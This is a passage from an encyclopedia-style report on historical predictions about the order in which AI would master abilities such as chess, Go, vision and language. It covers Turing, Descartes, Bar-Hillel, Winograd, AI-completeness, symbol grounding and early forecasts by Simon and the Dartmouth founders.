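# Historical predictions of which cognitive abilities AI would master last

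## What it means to predict the order of abilities

In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing compared activities that a thinking machine might take up and called learning languages "the most human" of them.

Since the field of artificial intelligence (AI) began, people have predicted which human abilities machines will reach early and which late. The forecasters include AI researchers, philosophers who doubted them, economists who study employment, and panels of experts answering surveys. Many put language at or near the end. Others put seeing and moving there, arguing that what a toddler does without effort is harder to engineer than what a mathematician does with great effort. Neither group got the whole order right. Programs could converse fluently before they had many of the abilities that had looked simpler. Turing's phrase "most human" is compatible with either view, because it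 doesn't mean "last". To infer that machines will reach the most human ability last, a forecaster needs a further premise about what makes an ability hard for a machine.

### Order and date

An order prediction is a claim that machines will reach one ability before another. It needs no dates. If machines reach ability A in 1997, a prediction that A comes before B is correct whether they reach B in 2016 or in 2097.

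In 1997, after IBM's computer Deep Blue had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told a reporter that a computer might need a hundred years to beat humans at the board game Go, "maybe even longer". AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go master Lee Sedol in 2016. Hut had the order right but the date wrong by some eighty years, as he admitted in a New York Times article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. The order was safe to predict because a computer had already beaten the chess champion when he spoke. The opposite mistake is just as possible. Someone who predicted in 1990 that computers would master Go in 2016 and chess in 2030 would have had the right year for Go but the wrong order.

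A prediction that machines will master an ability by 2020 is wrong if none has done so by the end of that year, but a prediction that they will master chess before Go can't be tested until a machine masters one of the two, however many decades that takes. Whichever game is mastered first then settles it.

The order in which AI masters abilities also doesn't show that each one is a step towards the next. AI mastered chess before Go, but that doesn't mean chess programs were a stage on the way to Go programs. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, describes what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, the belief that every improvement in a program, however trivial, is progress along a single line towards full intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards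 the moon.

### Three meanings of "last"

When forecasters say AI will master an ability last, they may mean that it is the hardest to build or that it will arrive latest. The two often differ, because arrival also depends on hardware, money and what researchers find interesting. For example, according to the essay *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, computers became much better at recognising objects in pictures around 2012 and 2013, when researchers began to run neural networks on graphics processors, although most of the scientific ideas dated from the 1980s. If so, part of the long delay was due to the price and speed of chips, and anyone who judges the difficulty of the problem by the length of the delay will overestimate it.

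People have also used "last" in a different sense, for the ability whose mastery would show that AI had mastered all the others too. The reporter who interviewed Hut wrote in 1997 that a computer could not play decent Go without the kind of intuitive knowledge that marks human intelligence, and that victory over a human champion would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing". He took back this claim in 2016. AlphaGo could only recognise patterns on a Go board, and could not have switched even to a similar game with different rules.

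Researchers call a problem "AI-complete" if they believe that only a machine able to do everything else a human mind does could solve it. Shapiro applies the term to language, vision and robotics in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*. If each of the three requires general intelligence, they must all be solved together. Used this way, "last" describes how abilities depend on one another rather than the order in which they arrive. A machine that fully had one of these abilities and plainly lacked another would refute the claim that all three are AI-complete.

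### Three measures of difficulty

Most predictions of the order in which AI would master abilities rest on a view of which abilities are hard. People have measured difficulty in at least three ways, and they haven't always noticed which one they were using.

The most natural measure of difficulty is how hard a task is for an adult human, judged by how long it takes, how much training it needs, and how many people fail at it. This measure is somewhat useful for predicting how machines will do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) timed people on a set of tasks and found that AI systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. It also found that the prediction is imperfect, and the times depend on who is hired. People new to a project can take longer than its regular staff, and highly skilled people can be far faster than the average employee.

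Outside software, difficulty for people is a weaker guide to difficulty for AI. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of programs that operate a computer on a user's behalf, 76.3% of the tasks rated hard for people were also hard for the programs, but so were 44.4% of the tasks rated easy. On the Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026), models generally did better on the items that people found easy, but OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items on which all three human judgments had been wrong. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which covers the scoring of short answers written by children, reports no reliable link between how well human raters agree with each other on an item and how well a model does on it. Each of these studies compares tasks of one broad kind. An order prediction usually compares tasks of different kinds, such as conversation and walking, and there is even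 less evidence that human effort is a good measure of difficulty for AI in those comparisons. Mitchell raises this objection by asking "Challenging for whom?" in response to DeepMind's researchers, who had described Go as one of "the most challenging of domains".

Evolutionary age is a separate measure. The idea is that natural selection has refined sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning for very little time, so the older abilities feel easy to us even though they are intricate. This is the usual explanation of Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's claim that adult reasoning is easy for machines and infant skills are hard. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that the abilities people needed to survive come most naturally to them, though these need not be simple, and that people are bad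 at chess even though playing it well is not computationally difficult. Nobody can observe how long selection has worked on a given task, so *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) uses the spread in performance between people as a stand-in, on the reasoning that long-optimised abilities should vary little from one person to the next. That is plausible, but it is a further assumption on top of the one that older abilities are more intricate.

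A builder of machines wants to know how much engineering work is needed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated this for his imitation game, now known as the Turing test, in which a judge conversing by text tries to tell a machine from a person. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the game satisfactorily, and that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, writing 10⁹ digits would take one person a million days, or sixty people about 46 years without days off. Turing suggested that sixty workers might finish in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

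Evolutionary age and adult effort can give opposite predictions about the same machine. Take a robot that plays chess on a real board. Adults pick up a piece without thinking but need years to learn which move to make, and grasping is ancient while chess is recent. Engineers found the choice of move easier to program than the movement of the arm, as evolutionary age predicts and adult effort does not. For conversation, both measures predict that machines should have little difficulty. Adults converse with little thought, and conversation is young in evolution compared with sight or movement, so it should be fairly easy by Moravec's reasoning too. Yet in 2021 Mitchell still counted it among the hardest challenges for machines. Much of the disagreement over where language belongs in the order comes from this mismatch.

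The choice of tasks can also make human and machine abilities look like opposites. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing noughts and crosses, and many are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading an undeciphered script. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that AI researchers seldom discuss either kind. That leaves the tasks where people and machines differ, and among those, what is easy for one is bound to look hard for the other. The essay gives examples but no count of tasks. Still, its argument fits the results from *OSWorld 2.0* and the Dutch puzzles, where researchers fixed the set of tasks in advance and human and machine difficulty rose together, though loosely.

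### Rules, learning and language models

Engineering work depends on the method, and the methods have changed twice in ways that matter for the forecasts.

From the 1950s to the 1980s the dominant approach was symbolic AI. Programmers wrote down what a machine should know in symbols that stood for things and relations, along with rules for drawing conclusions from them. Such a program could work out how to stack blocks in a required arrangement, because a few rules describe everything that can happen to a block. It is harder to write such rules for ordinary life. Turing had already given the example of a driver who stops at red and goes at green and then meets a traffic light showing both, and he agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every such case. The expert systems of the 1980s, programs that held the rules of a specialist's trade, ran into this difficulty. Mitchell recounts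 that they failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists relied on common-sense knowledge they didn't know they had and so never wrote down.

Machine learning replaces written rules with examples. The programmer supplies data and a procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs fit the data. Turing proposed something close to this in 1950, after estimating that writing the program by hand would take sixty workers. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind, which he hoped would contain rather little mechanism, and then educating it. He expected that the teacher would often not know what was happening inside the machine. Deep learning, the dominant form since about 2010, trains many-layered networks, loosely modelled on the brain, on very large collections of data.

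Go shows how the change in methods affected estimates of difficulty. Deep Blue had won at chess mainly by searching through huge numbers of possible continuations. The Computer History Museum's *AI and Play, Part 2* gives the number of options at a turn as about 38 in chess and up to 361 in Go, which has some 10¹⁷⁰ possible board positions, so search alone was hopeless. AlphaGo learned from millions of moves by human players, then from games against itself, and used what it learned to search much more selectively. The rules of Go had not changed since 1997. Hut's estimate of a hundred years had been reasonable for the methods he knew, and it is fair to read most predictions of order as likewise applying only to the methods known at the time.

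Engineers use deep learning to train a language model on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually train it further to follow instructions. The same training teaches the model to translate, summarize and do other tasks, with varying quality, without a hand-written grammar or a separate program for each task. Early forecasters mostly pictured each ability as a separate project with its own finishing date. When abilities come from the same training run, their order depends a good deal on how well a model must perform each one to count as having mastered it.

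### When an ability counts as reached

"Mastered" can mean that a program passed a test, that it performs as well as an expert, or that people can rely on it in daily use.

Tests are often named for broader abilities than they measure. Mitchell discusses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and similar collections of language exercises on which programs outscored people, which led to headlines about computers reading better than humans. The exercises covered only a narrow kind of reading, and programs could often answer correctly without the skill by exploiting statistical regularities in the questions. "Human level" has also referred to different standards. The people in these comparisons were typically crowd workers paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, whereas AlphaGo had to beat one of the strongest Go players alive. Language poses a special problem because, as Shapiro observes, nobody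 has well-defined criteria for whether a *person* understands a language, so there can be none for a program. He also describes how people change what they count as AI after a program achieves it. James Slagle's SAINT, which solved integrals at the level of first-year calculus students, counted as AI when it was new, but many people no longer regard its far stronger commercial successors as AI.

Requiring higher reliability shifts the dates further. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses measurements by Kwa and colleagues to compare the length of task that a system completes 50% of the time with the length it completes 80% of the time. The 80% length is about a quarter of the 50% length. Both lengths were doubling every seven months at the time, so they would take fourteen months to quadruple. If the pattern holds across models, a task that the best systems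 completed 50% of the time would therefore be one they completed 80% of the time about fourteen months later.

That lag differs between abilities, so a stricter standard can change their order as well as delay them. A mistake in driving can kill someone, whereas a mistake in Go can only lose a game. Waymo was testing self-driving cars on public roads years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, so driving came before Go if a supervised trial is enough. The forecasts that Mitchell collected set a stricter standard, promising millions of fully self-driving cars by 2020. Driving had still not met that standard in mid-2021, so Go came first.

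A milestone is a task stated precisely enough that one can tell whether and when a machine did it. One can check that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, or that a program outscored crowd workers on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, but "machines can read" is too vague to check. This report therefore counts an ability as reached only at a stated milestone. Where two milestones for the same ability give different years, as they do for driving, this report gives both.

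## Why language was treated as the final achievement

People who expected AI to master language last had four main reasons: only humans have it, using it takes knowledge of everything people talk about, a machine that had it would have every other mental ability too, and words get their meaning from a body that senses and acts. Several of them went further and argued that machines would never converse. That argument supports placing language last only if it doesn't apply equally to other abilities, such as chess or walking.

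### Only humans speak

In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes stated something close to a milestone for language. He gave two tests for telling a real person from a machine built to look like one. *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)* reproduces them in French and English. One test is conversation. Descartes granted that a machine might utter words, even fitting ones, such as a cry of pain when touched in a certain place. But he could not conceive of a machine that varied its words enough to answer the meaning of everything said in its presence, as even the dullest human beings do. The other test is to watch what the machine does. Descartes thought it might do some things better than people, as a clock keeps time, but would fail at others that a person could manage.

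Both tests rest on Descartes's premise that reason is a "universal instrument" that works in every situation, whereas a machine's parts need a specific arrangement for each action. He thought it "morally impossible", meaning impossible in practice, for a machine to have enough arrangements for every situation.

Arithmetic supports him for machines of that kind. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, sequences of a hundred words. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them made sense, there would be 10²⁰⁰ short conversations, each needing its own part. In the 1950s the American computing pioneers John McCarthy and Claude Shannon objected that such a machine could in principle win Turing's game by looking up its replies in "a suitable dictionary" (Gonçalves, 2024, *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*), though nobody could build a dictionary of that size.

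A general-purpose computer doesn't need a separate part for each reply, because it can work replies out. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing answered that saying a machine can't behave in diverse ways is just saying that it has little storage. The Manchester computer of the time held about 165,000 binary digits, so it could be in about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ different states. A thousand binary digits are enough to give each of the 10³⁰⁰ sequences its own state, so the number of states was no obstacle even in 1950. But Turing's answer doesn't supply the program that gets from each state to an apt reply.

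In the nineteenth century the debate was about animals. Replying to Charles Darwin in 1875, the Oxford philologist Max Müller called language something tangible that every human has and no other animal does. Darwin held that it had grown out of the signals animals make to one another. In *Thought And Language*, the novelist Samuel Butler names Müller among three well-known writers who accepted evolution for plants and animals but not for the whole of human nature. Müller came to believe that neither reason nor language can exist without the other, and he challenged doubters to try reckoning without numbers, whether spoken, written or otherwise marked. His view implies that a machine can't have language without reason, though he made no forecast about machines himself.

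The Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson applied this line of thought to computers in his Lister Oration on 9 June 1949, which the *British Medical Journal* printed that month as *The mind of mechanical man*. He would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had done so. It would also have to form concepts and find suitable words for them by itself. He considered a machine that could only use words no more than a cleverer parrot. Gonçalves quotes him as placing the "sudden and mysterious leap from the highest animal to man" in speech because, he argued, conceptual thinking requires words.

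Jefferson's demand for feeling applies equally to every ability, so it doesn't imply that machines would master any particular one last. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without feeling pleasure, so by that standard machines haven't mastered chess either. Jefferson's demand for new concepts and new words comes closer to a prediction about order, since a machine can play chess without producing them.

Turing replied that the only way to be sure a machine feels is to be the machine, and that the same holds for other people. He proposed an oral examination instead, in which the examiner asks the author of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the author answers that it wouldn't scan. If a machine could keep this up, Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call it "an easy contrivance". *Can machines think*, an early philosophical reply, objected that if a machine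 said it had toothache, we might suppose there was a gramophone record inside, and that we would hesitate to attribute conscious thought even to a parrot that argued like a man. This objection allows that a machine might talk as well as a person, whereas Descartes had claimed that its answers would reveal that it was a machine. It therefore gives no basis for predicting when a machine will talk that well.

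Even if Müller was right that no animal has language, concluding that machines will master it last requires assuming that they acquire abilities in the order evolution produced them, starting with those people share with animals. Müller's own example of reckoning counts against that assumption. He considered reckoning as exclusively human as speech, yet calculating machines came long before any machine that could converse. No animal plays chess or does calculus either. Many different abilities are exclusively human, and knowing that they are doesn't tell us which ones machines will master early.

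The argument that AI would master language last is stronger if it starts from how rare language is. Eyes evolved many times in unrelated animals, but full language evolved only once, so it may be hard to evolve. It could equally be rare because few species had much to gain from speech. Engineers also don't have to repeat the evolutionary process, because they have human sentences to copy from.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, debated with Turing and Jefferson at Manchester in October 1949. According to Gonçalves, he held that a machine can perform any art to the extent that someone can specify its rules. This implies that machines should master chess early, because it has definite rules, and good conversation late, because nobody can write down its rules. Notes of the discussion, published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, record the mathematician Max Newman telling Polanyi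 that logic could not settle the question of minds and machines and that people would have to work on it experimentally.

### Understanding a sentence takes knowledge of the world

Polanyi did not say what the missing rules would contain, but the Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave an example in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). Little John looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children. Many languages have different words for the two, so a translator has to choose.

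When English speakers read a story in which a toy box is in the pen, they take "pen" to mean a playpen without noticing the choice. To do this, they need to know that a toy box is much larger than a writing pen and much smaller than a playpen, and that an object must be smaller than whatever it is inside. Grammar doesn't help, because "pen" is a noun in both senses, and a dictionary lists both senses without indicating which is meant. A program might pick the playpen because "toy" occurs nearby, but the same rule would give the wrong answer if the story said that the ink was in the pen.

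Bar-Hillel concluded that no existing or imaginable program could make the choice. His colleagues suggested giving the machine the knowledge it lacked. He replied that this would require a universal encyclopedia, which he considered a fantasy because the facts people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. This part of his argument is weak because a computer can derive "more than five" from "eight", so a finite store of facts can yield endlessly many. The harder problem is working out which facts and inferences are needed to understand a given sentence.

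*The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel's survey, says in its contents list that it is unreasonable to aim for fully automatic, high-quality translation, but that partly mechanized, high-quality translation is attainable in the near future. In a 1962 article he wrote that fully autonomous translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts, and he described those who agreed as a small but apparently growing minority. Machine translation disappointed its sponsors in the 1960s, but that alone doesn't show that he had found the reason.

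*Five Generations of MT* describes two ways to treat the knowledge that canoes go in rivers, either as part of the meaning of "canoe" or as merely a fact about the world. It says the philosophical distinction may not be clear, but that the two views lead to different results when people try to program the information. If such knowledge is part of what words mean, the work has an end, since a language has a limited number of words, but if it is knowledge about the world, a programmer has to describe the world.

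In 1972, the American computer scientist Terry Winograd published a pair of sentences that require knowledge of people, rather than of objects, to understand. In the version later researchers usually quote, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence" or because "they advocated violence". "They" refers to the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second, although the sentences have the same grammar and differ by one verb.

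A reader who gets both right knows that councils issue permits and are supposed to keep order, and that demonstrations sometimes turn violent. The reader also knows that officials who fear violence have a motive to refuse a permit, and that applicants who advocate violence give officials a reason to refuse. If the demonstrators are all women, a French translator also has to decide who "they" are, because the word becomes *ils* for the councilmen and *elles* for the demonstrators. Context can also change the usual reading. If an earlier sentence had said that militants who wanted a riot controlled the council and that the demonstrators were pacifists, a reader might take "they advocated violence" to describe the councilmen. A program therefore has to weigh which reading better explains the refusal, and can't rely on a fixed fact about councils.

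These examples show that understanding ordinary sentences takes knowledge from outside the language, but not that language comes last. A machine could have all the knowledge these sentences require, such as that a toy box fits in a playpen, and still lack the physical skill to lift one in. The argument also assumes that someone must supply the knowledge before the machine can handle language. If a machine can learn facts about boxes and councils from text, it can acquire language and knowledge together.

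### AI-completeness

The term "AI-complete" dates from the 1980s. Researchers usually credit it to Fanya Montalvo, and Erik Mueller used it in his 1987 doctoral dissertation. It is modeled on "NP-complete", a term from computational complexity theory.

NP is a class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one may take very long. "Quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is deciding whether a given map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a quick procedure *f* that turns every instance *x* of A into an instance *f(x)* of B with the same answer. To reduce the map problem to one about logic, one can write a formula stating that each country is red, green or blue and that no two neighbours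 share a colour. Some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula exactly when the colouring exists, so a quick method for such formulas would also give a quick method for maps.

A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that the satisfiability of logical formulas is NP-complete, and Richard Karp showed the same for many other problems the following year. A fast algorithm for any of these problems could be used to solve all the others quickly.

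By analogy with NP-completeness, the claim about language would be that every task of human intelligence reduces to understanding language. Nobody has proved this, and it isn't clear what a proof would look like, because "every task of human intelligence" has no definition comparable to that of NP. There is an informal case, though, because an examiner can use Winograd's device to turn many pieces of knowledge into questions about a pronoun. In "The bridge collapsed under the lorry because it was too weak", "it" refers to the bridge, but if "weak" is changed to "heavy", "it" refers to the lorry. Turing made the general point in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* when he said that questions and answers suit almost any field of human endeavour. But he also ruled that the interrogator may not demand practical demonstrations, so a machine can be asked to solve a chess problem but only to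 talk about riding a bicycle.

The analogy with NP-completeness has another flaw that matters more for forecasts. NP-completeness concerns methods that solve every instance of a problem exactly. Delivery firms can plan routes even though the underlying problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP, because they only need good routes. Similarly, a machine might converse very well without having every human ability, even if perfect understanding of language required them all. And even if language were AI-complete, that would imply that it would be mastered along with the other AI-complete problems, not after them.

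The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a careful version of this view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that if somebody built an AI that understood natural language as well as a human adult, they would "in all likelihood" either already have an AI that could do everything else human intelligence can do, or be "a very short step" from one. He allowed that language could come slightly before the other abilities, but considered a long gap unlikely. The statement contains no date, but a reader who accepts it should expect general AI soon after a machine reaches adult-level language.

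### Words and bodies

The remaining argument is that a machine needs a body before it can master language. According to Gonçalves, Turing thought in 1948 that learning languages would be the most impressive field for a machine, but he set it aside because it seemed "to depend rather too much on sense organs and locomotion". He preferred chess at that stage, but chose conversation for his test two years later.

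In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the difficulty of connecting symbols to what they stand for. For example, someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese-only dictionary will go endlessly from one string of unknown symbols to another. *Language Writ Large* (2024) summarizes how this problem applies to language models, which have no sensory experience of what their words stand for. One of the remedies it lists is giving systems sensory input or some interaction with the physical world.

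The argument doesn't require a person to have touched or seen everything they can name. Most people learn "unicorn" or "parliament" from other words. A dictionary can be drawn as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. Where the arrows form a circle, a learner must know at least one of its words from some other source. A set containing at least one word from every circle is enough, since the learner can get the rest from definitions. *GPT on Gubelmann on Harnad on Symbol Grounding*, a machine-written account of a dispute on this point, calls the smallest such set a minimal grounding set and argues that a language model has none. It argues this against the philosopher Gubelmann's view that such models don't need direct grounding.

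If the argument is right, a machine needs enough perception to ground a starting vocabulary before it can have language, but it doesn't need an adult's full perception and dexterity. In 1950 Turing cited Helen Keller, who was educated despite being deaf and blind from early childhood, as evidence that teaching works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. Keller could still touch and move, so her case shows that a learner can do without some senses, but not that a learner can do without all of them.

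The argument also conflates two claims. The first is that words mean nothing to a machine unless it has sensed what they refer to. The second is that a machine without senses will use words badly. Only the second implies anything about the order in which AI would master abilities. But a table of sizes would be enough for a machine to interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly, even if it had never sensed a box. Even if machines do need senses to use words well, language needn't be difficult. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it would be fairly easy once perception and action were in place.

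### What would refute each argument

Descartes's argument would fail if a machine could respond to the meaning of whatever anyone said to it, about as well as the least able human speaker. The person questioning the machine would have to be free to choose the topic, because Descartes already allowed that a machine could produce a few fitting phrases. Calculators are already a counterexample to the inference from "only humans do it" to "machines will do it last".

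A program that chose the right sense of "pen" in new sentences would refute Bar-Hillel's claim that no program could. The test should include sentences in which the usual answer is wrong, such as one from a story about a giant ornamental pen with a box inside it. To refute his premise that the choice takes knowledge, someone would also have to show that the program succeeded without that knowledge, for instance by exploiting which words tend to occur together. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a later test built from sentences like the one about the councilmen, was designed to exclude that shortcut.

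A machine that understood language as well as an adult but failed at some other ordinary intellectual task would refute the completeness argument, provided that both sides had agreed beforehand on what counts as success at each. Otherwise a defender could reply that the failure shows the machine never fully understood language, and nothing could count against the argument. To test Bostrom's version, the two sides would also have to agree on how long the "very short step" is. If they agreed on five years, a machine that still lacked the other ability six years after it understood language would be evidence against him.

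A system trained on text alone could refute the claim that a machine without senses will use words badly. It would have to talk about physical things as aptly as people do, for example by noticing that the parts in a description could not fit together. A system also trained on pictures would be a poor test, because the pictures might have supplied the grounding. No such test could refute the claim that a machine without senses does not understand what its words mean. *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025) describes people who accept that language models have passed the Turing test but deny that they are intelligent, in line with John Searle's Chinese Room Argument. Searle argued that a person could answer questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding a word. This position is compatible with any date for the first machine that converses like an adult.

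## What AI's founders and critics expected, 1948 to 1979

Turing set language aside in 1948 because he had decided to build a machine with almost no body. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report written that year for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he first considered replacing a whole man with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain, which could learn by roaming the countryside. He thought this was probably the sure way to make a thinking machine, but far too slow and impractical. He proposed to build little more than the brain instead, so he needed subjects that such a machine could work on.

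In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", Alan Turing listed five fields suited to a thinking machine with almost no body: games such as chess and poker, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He favoured those that require little contact with the outside world. Games and cryptography were the most suitable. To play chess, a machine would only have to tell positions on a special board apart and announce its moves. Translation and mathematics were less suitable, and he advised keeping to branches of mathematics that make little use of diagrams. Language learning was the least suitable, and he doubted that such a machine could do it. He expected cryptography to be the most rewarding field because a codebreaker works much as a physicist does, with intercepted messages as the evidence and the cipher system as the laws of nature.

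Turing put translation closer to chess than to learning a language. He may have thought of it as turning one text into another, as codebreaking does. Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen, published twelve years later, suggests Turing underestimated how much a translator has to know about the world.

Turing was listing where to begin with a machine that has no body. His objection to language would be much weaker for a machine with cameras and wheels. His report also stayed unpublished until the late 1960s, so it can hardly have shaped what most other researchers expected in the 1950s.

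### Turing's two starting points in 1950

At the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing asked again where to begin. Many people favoured a very abstract activity such as chess. Another option was to give the machine the best sense organs that money can buy and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. Turing didn't know which was right and thought that "both approaches should be tried". He had considered language infeasible two years earlier, but now saw it as a possible first step because he was willing to consider a machine with good senses.

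Turing gave a date for only one achievement. He believed that in about fifty years, or around 2000, a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of questions. This requires much less than an adult's command of language. Suppose that interrogators who can't tell the machine from the person guess, and are right half the time. A machine could then meet Turing's standard even if they recognised it in 40% of games, because guessing in the other 60% would bring them to 70% correct overall.

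Turing's storage estimates also imply that, if storage were the main obstacle, machines would converse before they could see as well as people do. He put the capacity of the brain at between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits and inclined towards the lower figure. He believed that only a very small fraction was used for the higher types of thinking and that most of it probably held visual impressions. He allowed 10⁹ digits for the imitation game, a tenth of his lowest estimate for the brain, and added that this would be enough "at any rate against a blind man". Turing didn't conclude that conversation would come before vision, because he thought the main obstacle was programming.

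### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a study of "artificial intelligence", a term they introduced in the proposal. They planned for ten people to work for two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in the summer of 1956. They based the study on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

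In "A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955), John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon listed seven problems: the use of automatic computers, how to program a computer to use a language, networks of artificial neurons, a theory of how much work a calculation takes, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity. They thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on one or more of these in a summer. This was optimistic, but a significant advance on neural networks would have met the prediction even without any progress on language.

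The Dartmouth proposal doesn't rank its seven problems by difficulty. It does give a reason for taking up language early, speculating that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. If so, progress on reasoning would depend on progress with language, and language could not come last. Turing had taken almost the opposite approach in 1948, looking for kinds of thinking that a machine could do before it learned a language. Brooks points out that the proposal neither describes human intelligence nor argues that machines could have it, so readers can't tell from it which of the seven problems was considered hardest.

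### Chess, theorems and music within ten years

Two of the researchers at Dartmouth, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, were already writing programs that solved problems. In a 1958 paper on chess programs, they and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated "to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In chess the possible continuations multiply too fast for anyone to examine them all, so a player has to pick out the few that matter. Newell, Shaw and Simon thought people did this with heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing the best answer, and that heuristics also explained problem solving in general.

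Turing recommended chess in 1948 because it requires so little contact with the world. His reasoning implied that machines could master chess early without having mastered much else. Newell, Shaw and Simon instead valued chess because they thought a good chess program would need much of what makes people intelligent. If they were right, a chess champion should come not long before a machine that could solve many other kinds of problems.

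The best-known predictions of the period come from Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), which Simon gave as an address on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions such as scheduling a factory. Simon told his audience that their methods worked only for well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by known procedures. He said that most important decisions are ill-structured. An executive who drafts a policy on sick leave, for example, is "searching for words, not numbers". He claimed that heuristics had now made ill-structured problems accessible to computers. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) includes a long extract from the address.

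He then made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most psychological theories would be either computer programs or descriptions in words of such programs.

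Simon admitted that examples of successful heuristic programs were still "very few". His main example was the program he, Newell and Shaw had written to find proofs in logic. He also mentioned a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, a computer that designed small electric motors, another that played a fair game of draughts, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, which composed counterpoint in the style of Palestrina.

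The four predictions share a deadline, so they don't indicate which would come true first. None of them concerns language. Simon mentioned that other research centres were working on translation, but gave no date for it. He also said that "in a visible future" computers would handle the whole range of problems to which people have applied their minds. That range includes language, but he did not say whether machines would master it before or after chess.

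Only the chess prediction is a clear milestone, because a match can settle it. The others depend on words such as "important" and "considerable". A judge whom Simon considered competent had already told him that the ILLIAC's music was aesthetically interesting, so the third prediction may have needed little more than stronger praise from more critics. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gives an example of how wrong judgments of a theorem's importance could be. The cybernetician Ross Ashby praised a program by Herbert Gelernter for finding a geometry proof that, he said, the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The theorem was elementary: an isosceles triangle has two equal angles. Dreyfus traced the proof back to Pappus, who had announced it around the year 300.

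People have scored the four predictions very differently. *General AI and the principle of optimism* (Acquisition Talk, 2019) counts only the chess prediction as having come true. Simon, however, told the philosopher William Rapaport by email that he regarded the four as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He didn't explain how he had scored them. A computer beat the world chess champion about thirty years after the deadline Simon set in 1957, so the chess prediction counts as a success only if the result matters more than the timing.

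In 1965, in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work a man can do. Minsky agreed in 1967, writing that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Simon's prediction set 1985 as the latest date for every ability, without saying which would come last. It also covered only whether machines could do a job, not whether they would do it more cheaply than people. In 1960, Simon had expected people to keep an economic advantage in some work that needs eyes, hands and legs.

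### Where the founders disagreed

Other researchers thought perception had to come first. Dreyfus quotes Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, who worked on pattern recognition and argued that people solve problems by picking out what matters from a mass of sensory data. They suspected that successes in mechanical problem solving would remain "isolated technical triumphs" until programs could do the same. They also observed that every program of the time depended on its programmer to supply the features it looked for, and they could "barely guess" how to overcome this dependence.

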